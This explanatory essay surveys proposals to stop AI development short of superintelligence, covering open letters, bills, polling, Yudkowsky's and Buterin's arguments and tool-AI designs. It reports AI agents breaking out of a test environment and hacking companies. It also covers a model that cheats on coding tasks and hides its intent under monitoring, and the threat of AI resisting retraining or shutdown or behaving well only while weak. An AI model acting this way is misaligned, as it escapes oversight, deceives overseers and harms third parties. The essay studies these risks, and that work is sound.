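# Stopping AI short of superintelligence: whether it is desirable, and how society could absorb the AI it would keep

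## What stopping short of superintelligence means, and who has proposed it

Stopping short of superintelligence means that governments halt AI development, by law or treaty, before it produces systems far more capable than people, while keeping the powerful AI that already exists. Between 2023 and 2026, the proposal moved from open letters into draft legislation. Its supporters include scientists who helped found modern AI and some people who otherwise welcome almost any new technology. Some critics would rather slow AI down than stop it, and others would do neither.

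### The terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use nearly this definition and say the field has no agreed one. The differences matter when writing a law. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than "virtually all".

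Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A system that did every desk job about as well as a competent employee would be AGI but not superintelligence. People disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

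AI short of superintelligence may match or beat experts in many fields but does not surpass humanity in every field. This includes all AI now on sale and probably much that nobody has built yet, so supporters of a stop think they would be giving up less than it sounds.

People often confuse four different policies. A permanent ban prohibits superintelligence with no end date. A conditional ban prohibits it until the world meets stated conditions. A temporary pause stops developers for a while from making frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) more capable. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

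The two bans apply to a kind of system, so in principle they change nothing until somebody comes close to building one. A pause takes effect immediately because it applies to all progress at the frontier, whatever level it has reached. If nobody can agree on anything further, a six-month pause lapses and development resumes, while a conditional ban stays in force and the people who want to build have to argue for lifting it.

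### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with the parameters set more or less at random. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of repetitions, the network predicts text very well and has learned a great deal about the world. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks with a checkable result, such as repairing a faulty program, rewarding success.

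All this takes data, algorithms and a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For the first stage, engineers estimate it as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments. Each fragment takes about two operations per parameter to make the guess and four to work out the correction. A network with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion fragments therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers like compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year.

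Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems doing meaningful parts of the work of designing and training their successors, with each generation potentially building the next one faster than humans could. If the first generation took six months and each one doubled the speed of research, the next would take three months, the one after that six weeks, and the whole endless series would fit inside a year. This is only an illustration, since a shortage of chips or slow experiments could break the doubling at any step. But it explains why people who are relaxed about today's models can still be frightened of the next few. Part of the process is already under way. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI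 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Every proposal to stop or slow AI development targets some part of this process. A moratorium on data centres limits chips, a compute threshold limits training runs, and a halt to recursive self-improvement limits how developers may do research. A ban on superintelligence prohibits the product and leaves regulators to decide which inputs to control.

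As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. In June and July, the US government held up several of the newest models because of their capabilities, forcing Anthropic to suspend two for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, according to Nolan. These models still make up facts, and their developers cannot reliably get them to behave as intended.

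### The calls for a stop, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause, though Fortune (2023) noted that it did not explain how anyone would verify it. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but allowed labs to keep refining existing systems. Roussel and colleagues count more than 30,000 signatories, but no major lab paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed this statement, which did not ask them to stop any of their work.

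FLI's second attempt, the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025, dropped the time limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety later put the number of signatures at over 50,000.

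The signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the text, because the prohibition's effect depends on how hard the first condition is to meet. The prohibition works like a strict licensing rule if alignment (making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend) turns out to be tractable, but it is permanent if alignment turns out to be impossible. The one-sentence text also leaves open who would certify a scientific consensus and how large a majority counts as buy-in.

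In 2026 the calls began to come from people with some power to act on them. In March the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) circulated a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres that quoted both FLI texts. On 4 June Anthropic asked for a mechanism that would let labs around the world pause together, which no other frontier lab had openly done, according to Axios. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), misstated this as a call for the pause itself, and much of the public argument that followed also confused having the means to pause with actually pausing.

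Attention surged in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into other companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

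On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill has not become law. The same day, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws described the summer's incidents as "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by the following week there were bills against superintelligent AI in both Britain and the United States.

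Later that month the subject came up at the United Nations General Assembly. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives FLI's account of the week. On 21 September, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. None of these requests amounts to a ban. FLI went further and called for every country to license AI companies and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement.

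Most of the new support has been for the milder requests. The companies and the Secretary-General have asked for AI development to be paced, or for the means to pace it, while calls for a prohibition still come mainly from campaigners, scientists and a few legislators.

### What the public has agreed to

The 2025 Statement makes public buy-in a condition for building superintelligence, so polls are directly relevant to whether that condition is met. Almost all of them come from the United States.

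Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC asked a similar question on 24–28 September of 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the population. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The comparison is rough because Pew also recorded a "not sure" answer, but the share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed, even though the OpenAI incident and the bills came between the two surveys.

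The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The fullest poll on superintelligence itself is the one FLI released with its Statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and then rated reasons for and against developing it. FLI's headline figure was that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% thought that nobody should ever develop it, which leaves about 34% who would allow it after such proof.

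FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from the same survey that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That is a stretch, because the 95% is everyone except the 5% who want development "as quickly as possible". It includes people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and people with no clear view.

In the survey, 79% of people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. This is some evidence that the opposition does not rest on ignorance. But 52% of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, more than any other group the firm listed.

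These results depend heavily on wording. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, asking them to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, they favored a temporary ban by 63% to 17%. And 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, which is close to the first condition of the 2025 Statement. The ban that lost to safety standards was also much broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it would have covered any system more powerful than today's.

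Two polls from September 2026 came closer to the policy now under debate. In a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams. But the proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result doesn't show which part respondents supported.

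These polls suggest that a majority of Americans would support a ban on superintelligence until someone shows it is safe. They do not establish majority support for a permanent ban, or show how well support would hold up if a ban meant slower economic growth or later medical cures. An American sample also does not represent people in other countries, which a treaty would bind too.

### Four positions

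There are four main positions on these proposals. Some techno-optimists, who expect new technology to benefit people on the whole and are wary of restricting it, make an exception for superintelligence because a mistake with it could kill everyone. Advocates of tool AI want developers to instead build systems that stay under human direction because they are never highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Supporters of pacing would keep developing more capable AI, but only as fast as safety research and government can keep up. Opponents of stopping argue that delay would itself cause deaths, let China take the lead, or give governments too much power.

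Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether anyone can draw a line below superintelligence and hold every country to it, how many people would die waiting for treatments that faster development might bring, and how much the extra time would improve safety. People also disagree about how much good existing AI could do once firms, workers and public institutions had absorbed it, since a stop would give up less if models already built could still provide most of the benefit. Another dispute is about how a pause would end, because chips and ideas that accumulate in the meantime (an overhang) could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it does.

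## Techno-optimists who would stop where a mistake could be fatal

Some people who want to stop AI short of superintelligence are enthusiastic about almost every other technology. They like nuclear power, think regulators approve medicines too slowly, and believe that delaying an invention usually does more harm than its early faults. They make an exception for superintelligence because humanity might not survive the first serious mistake to learn from it. Whether that exception is justified depends largely on how much developers can learn about superintelligence from weaker AI.

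### Build, fail, repair

Societies have made most technology safe by using it, finding out how it fails and repairing it. Driverless taxis are going through this now. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an imminent hazard, and on 11 November barred them from freeways until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the company also stopped freeway rides in other states, and said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

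Days later Waymo filed two safety recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

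The repairs have not gone smoothly. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The US road safety regulator is also asking whether a 2025 software update stopped the cars from passing school buses that had their stop arms out. Most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

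Waymo can try again when a repair fails, because the cars, the passengers and the regulator are still there. The company's own analyses have found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Given this record, a techno-optimist would want more driverless cars. If California had made Waymo prove its cars faultless before the first one carried a passenger, the state would still be waiting while human drivers went on injuring people.

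### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for treating superintelligence differently runs like this:

1. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still change whatever went wrong.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone, or permanently take away people's power to correct it.
3. Nobody can yet give a superintelligence the right aims reliably.
4. So nobody should develop superintelligence by trial and error.

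This conclusion is narrower than a permanent ban. It would allow any AI whose failures people could survive, and it would allow superintelligence once somebody had a reliable way to give it the right aims. It is also a claim about what developers should do, so justifying a law requires assuming that they would otherwise proceed by trial and error. That seems a safe assumption, since they already train a model, test it, and train it again to suppress whatever went wrong.

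A small risk of unrecoverable failure becomes a large one if people keep taking it. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding such a failure is about 60% over 50 years (0.99⁵⁰) and about 37% over 100. Recoverable failures also add up, but society survives them. A fault that costs $1 billion a year to repair, for example, costs $50 billion over 50 years.

The 1% yearly risk and the assumption that it never falls are only illustrations. If people learned enough to halve the yearly risk every decade, starting from 1%, their chance of never having the fatal failure would level off at about 82%. So we can't draw a conclusion from the calculation until we know whether experience lowers the risk. The calculation also applies to a prohibition. If there were a 1% chance each year that a secret project would break the ban and end in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years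 would be the same 60%.

### Yudkowsky and Soares, and Buterin

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI has published a long online supplement to the book and drafted a treaty to enforce a halt.

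MIRI is not hostile to technology in general. *Are you anti-technology?*, a part of its supplement, champions nuclear energy, medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and the enhancement of human intelligence (which some people see as a way to eventually end a ban). MIRI would let customers who understand the dangers bet their own lives on a mad invention. It even defends London's coal-fired industrialisation, which gave many people lung cancer, because living standards rose across the board. MIRI sees superintelligence as different because of how many people it puts at risk. It distinguishes a person taking a deadly risk alone from a company taking one with its customers, and both from a bet with the whole species.

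Londoners never agreed to breathe coal smoke. If Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, their objection to superintelligence can't be mainly about consent. London survived its mistake and later cleaned up its air, but they don't expect anyone to get that chance with superintelligence. Their book divides time into a Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and an After, when a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". In the After, developers can rely only on the experiments they did Before.

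Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more of a techno-optimist but comes to a similar view. The podcast 80,000 Hours said his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" had managed the rare feat of pleasing both people who wanted to speed AI up and their opponents. Buterin thinks delaying technology in general by even a decade does enormous harm, and arguments for slowing it down make him "very uneasy". He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the dips from the world wars are tiny next to the overall rise. But he regards AI as a new type of mind that could displace humans as the dominant species. He argues that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas parts of civilisation would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and could rebuild.

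Buterin also has worries unrelated to a fatal accident. He doubts that people could be much more than pets in a world run by even a friendly superintelligence. And he fears that a handful of people could use AI to control a country permanently, so he is suspicious of any plan to save the world by giving a small group secretive and extreme powers.

He therefore proposes defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Defenses against pandemics include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people around the world could get within a month of a new disease appearing. Defenses against hackers include secure chips, hardened operating systems and better cryptography. He also likes tools that counter misinformation, such as Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows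 readers corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of.

Defences like these would make some fatal mistakes survivable, so a society could safely develop a wider range of AI by trial and error. Buterin accepts that sorting technologies into defensive and offensive ones is imperfect. An AI that finds security flaws, for instance, helps either attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first. It is also far from clear that any of these defences would hold against a superintelligence, which could study and plan around them.

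In his follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Buterin admitted that in 2023 he had made only "vague appeals" to avoid building superintelligence, and he suggested two strategies. He would start by making AI's users, deployers and developers legally liable for harm. If he became convinced liability wasn't enough, he would turn to a "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware for one or two years, according to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*. The pause would cut the world's computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025).

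Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Buterin fears a mistake that could leave no survivors, but he favours a much milder policy. They want a halt now, while he wants the ability to pause and would use it only if a gentler measure looked insufficient. His reasoning seems to call for a stronger policy, because a two-year pause that ends before anyone has solved the problem only postpones the mistake. His best defence is probably his fear of concentrated power, since somebody would have to enforce an open-ended ban, and he doesn't trust anyone to do it.

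### Whether one mistake could be final

People can't learn from a failure that kills them, but a failure can also be final without killing anyone. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to protect the ageing battery of Viking 1, a NASA probe that had been working on the surface of Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the story to warn against relying too much on fixing things later, because the ability to fix things can itself break. An AI that learned to resist retraining would likewise leave its developers unable to correct it, even if it had harmed no one yet.

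But a problem can allow only one attempt and still be easy. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* complains that the book dwells on reactor and spacecraft accidents and never mentions the reactors that worked and the crews that came home. Yudkowsky answers that nuclear and aerospace engineers understand the underlying physics, while AI developers have little idea what goes on inside their models. On his account, the difficulty comes from ignorance, and having only one attempt makes the consequences of ignorance much worse.

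Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the case that one could kill or disempower everyone rests on reasoning rather than experiments. It could have a motive, because whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, and at present people control those resources and can switch it off. It could also have the ability, because it would by definition beat the best humans at hacking, persuasion and strategy, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to connect it to the rest of the economy.

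Buterin calls this a speculative hypothesis, though one that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Some critics expect rival superintelligences to keep each other in check. Yudkowsky replies that such systems could make deals with each other that exclude people, but neither side has any observations to support its view.

The argument requires only that a final catastrophe could happen, but its strength depends on how likely that is. A one-in-a-billion chance would not justify banning anything useful. A 10% chance is far more than any regulator would tolerate, unless the alternative is also terrible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that it is when he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People who put the risk at several per cent or more can accept this part of the argument without settling on an exact figure.

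### Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over

The main objection is that AI improves by degrees. If models start misbehaving while they are still too weak to do serious harm, developers can study the misbehaviour and learn to prevent it, giving them years of practice before a model is dangerous. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that there would be no useful warning before a catastrophe. *preparing for a warning shot* argues that a useful warning now looks more likely, because AI has turned out to be very good at some things and bad at others, and because progress may be slow enough.

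Some developers have built plans on this hope. Anthropic published one, called Bumpers, on its Alignment Science Blog. It relies on the hypothesis that some known technique could probably expose a dangerously misaligned early AGI (here, roughly human-level AI) before it did unrecoverable harm. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers some evidence for optimism. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming and in other languages. Early human-level systems might therefore stay obedient when given more freedom, and people could then have them work on the rest of the alignment problem.

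Yudkowsky agrees that experiments on weaker AI teach something, but doubts that they teach enough. A reply quoted alongside *A non-review* argues that even if AI advances continuously, developers must still generalise from a stage where they can watch their failures to one where failure kills them. Yudkowsky points out that lending somebody ten dollars won't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a sensible thief would return the ten. An AI too weak to win a fight with humanity has a similar reason to behave, whatever its aims. Its aims may also change as developers make it more capable.

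Dangerous behaviour needn't grow in proportion to ability, either. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* observes that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. MIRI adds that AI developers are bad at diagnosing failures. They mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. By contrast, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the next seven missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded.

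MIRI's other favourite example, OceanGate, is weaker. The company took tourists to see the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible, which it fitted with sensors meant to warn if the hull began to fail. In July 2022 the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain after passengers heard a loud bang. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the vessel imploded and killed everyone aboard. MIRI's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* concludes that warning signs are little use without a theory to interpret them. But outside experts had enough theory to warn OceanGate, and so did its director of marine operations, whom it fired. The story is better evidence that a company with something to sell will explain a warning away. That is a good reason for outside regulation of AI, but it doesn't show that nobody will be able to interpret the warnings.

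Experiments on today's models could narrow the disagreement a little. If developers trained a model to give people good advice on ethical dilemmas and it then behaved better in very different situations, that would support the optimists. It would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if they trained the model on the failures they had already found, the equivalent of a Waymo recall, and it stopped making those mistakes but kept making others.

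Both results would measure how well lessons carry over between situations for a model of roughly fixed ability, but the central question is whether lessons carry over from weak models to vastly stronger ones.

Research at OpenAI shows that training can remove a warning sign. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) caught a model cheating on programming tasks by having a second model read its reasoning. When they penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on models' written reasoning. This is arguably a case of build, fail and repair working as it should in alignment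 research. It worked because the researchers could still check what the model had done, which developers might not be able to do with a system much cleverer than they are.

Developers have been fairly frank about how much they don't know. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Under Anthropic's later Bumpers plan, developers would still "muddle through" without a deep understanding. The company has a commercial interest in sounding more confident, so these admissions deserve some weight.

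Apparently, nobody can yet reliably give a superintelligence the right aims. Whether developers will learn how in time is much less clear, and no result from a weak model can rule out a surprise in a strong one. The balance tips towards caution because governments can lift a ban that turns out to be needless, although too late for people who died waiting for a cure, whereas nobody can undo an extinction.

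If Yudkowsky is right that "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence", it is hard to see what evidence could justify lifting a conditional ban. He has to rely on theory instead, as NASA does with Mars landings. NASA can't rehearse a landing on Mars, but it knows enough physics to design a probe that should work unless something surprising happens. Yet it lost the $813 million Mars Observer to such a surprise, probably because fuel vapours leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. If that level of understanding isn't enough when everyone's life is at stake, the conditional ban would last a very long time.

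### Whether the exception would cover engineered pathogens

If the argument is sound, it should apply beyond AI, and engineered pathogens are the obvious test. A contagious virus copies itself, crosses borders and can't be recalled as a faulty car can. Yudkowsky himself imagines asking an aerospace engineer for a highly contagious virus that would stop people ageing. He expects the engineer to laugh, because careful testing can't make up for having no good theory of how such a virus would work.

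Supporters of the exception also apply it outside AI. MIRI thinks humanity should retreat from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory, because it endangers people who never agreed to the risk. The exception doesn't cover most of biotechnology, since a cancer drug that goes wrong harms only the patients who took it.

The argument applies less strongly to pathogens than to superintelligence. Even a terrible engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors who could learn from it. And a virus can't study the defences against it, so the clean air, early detection and fast vaccines that Buterin wants could make a leak survivable. A techno-optimist could consistently want a ban on superintelligence but rely on defence against pathogens, with limits on the riskiest experiments.

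MIRI also weighs benefits when it discusses pathogen research. It says that gain-of-function research has produced next to nothing of value, but allows that the work might make sense if laboratories leaked less and the research yielded powerful medicines. By that reasoning, a risk to bystanders isn't enough on its own to justify a ban. People hope for far greater benefits from superintelligence than they ever did from gain-of-function research, so a supporter of a ban on superintelligence also has to show that those benefits are not worth the risk, or that AI short of superintelligence could deliver enough of them.

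## Building AI as a tool, and how much benefit that would bring

Supporters of tool AI think weaker systems could do most of what people hope superintelligence will do. They want developers to keep making AI more useful but avoid building systems that could replace their users altogether.

### Aguirre's three properties

The most detailed plan is in *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist and FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre (2025). He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. When he wrote, only people had all three to a high degree, and he thought an AI that also did could replace them wholesale.

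He gives each property a test. An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out long or complicated real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it works across many subjects, including some its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best (for a general system, across a broad range of tasks). The more of these properties a system has, the more its developer must do:

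| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees limits on risk, plus an off switch that nobody can remove |
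| Any model above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The cap of 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use is meant to rule out superintelligence, and only an international agreement could lift it.

Setting up a regulator takes years, so Aguirre would begin with liability. The maker of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it did, even if the maker had been careful, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer who showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive would face only ordinary liability, where the victim usually has to prove fault. Aguirre hopes companies would avoid the dangerous combination out of self-interest.

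AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an easy case. It excels at one task, can't do any other and takes no actions, so it is strong in intelligence but not in generality or autonomy. According to Aguirre, it also used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Anyone could train such a system without asking permission.

A driverless taxi is autonomous but not general. Aguirre doesn't say whether it has strong intelligence, but if driving at least as safely as a skilled person counts, Waymo's cars have two of the three properties, autonomy and strong intelligence. Under Aguirre's proposal, Waymo would then need a safety case and audits before release, but it wouldn't face the harsher liability.

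The best current models, such as Claude and OpenAI's Astra, are much harder to fit within Aguirre's rules. They can answer questions on almost any subject, match experts in many fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they appear to have all three properties. Aguirre would ban them outright only if they exceeded the cap, but he would require their developers to guarantee that they are controllable and aligned with human values, which nobody can do today. Applied strictly, his rules would take the best existing AI off the market until developers could give that guarantee, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone would leave it on sale.

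Selling the same model without its autonomy, as a program that only answers questions, might not be enough, because anyone who can run the model can restore the autonomy by writing a short program that runs its answers as computer commands. Aguirre allows for this by including in his test what a system could easily be made to do. He also admits that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the other two. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

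When a tool does need some autonomy, Aguirre wants a numerical limit on its chance of failure and a reason to believe the number. One way to provide that reason is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as always letting a person shut it down. In 2025 he thought this was practical only for short programs and simple properties. AI has since made it much easier. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Proofs like these could cover the software around a model, but they wouldn't show what the model itself will do, because nobody knows how to write "shares human values" as a mathematical property.

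Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous, comparing them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. A tool that obeys its user will also obey someone who wants to do harm. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives the example of someone who wants a new chemical weapon. Today that person has to find skilled chemists and persuade them to commit an obvious crime. A capable and loyal AI would remove both obstacles, so Aguirre would restrict which models developers can release for anyone to modify.

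### Services and scientists

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, had already argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that nobody needs a single all-purpose agent. He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task and then stops. His example is translation. An AI translator benefits from knowing a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but it uses that knowledge only to turn one text into another and doesn't need to make long-term plans.

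One of the services would be building new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. The improvement would happen across the whole collection of services, much as it does across an industry.

Drexler applies this to a standard worry about superintelligence, that an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He thinks no sensible organisation would give an AI "cure cancer" as a single task. Separate systems would propose experiments, model cells, manage budgets and criticise each other's plans. People would still decide what to fund, what to try on living subjects and how to treat patients, as the law often requires.

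*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by proposing Scientist AI, a design that tries to take the agency out of the model itself. One part comes up with theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Such a system could help to plan research without wanting anything. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment would not help us choose between them if both predict the same result. But if a positive result has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, getting one raises the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%. The system can work out which experiment would be most informative, and a person can decide whether to run it.

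LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, published its safety argument in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. LawZero argues that ordinary training can produce unwanted goals because models imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for pleasing them. Scientist AI would instead learn to treat "someone claimed X" as different from "X is true". Its training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. If its forecast swung an election, for example, it would earn nothing for having made the forecast come true. To do serious harm, the system would have to mislead people in a coordinated way across many separate answers, which its training gives it no reason to do.

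This mathematical argument rests on stated assumptions that LawZero still has to test by experiment. It covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of an agent built on top of it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that if the system succeeds, it will run into the same alignment failures as agents.

Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI to check the actions of agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very low, because if an agent took 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within 100 days would be about 63%.

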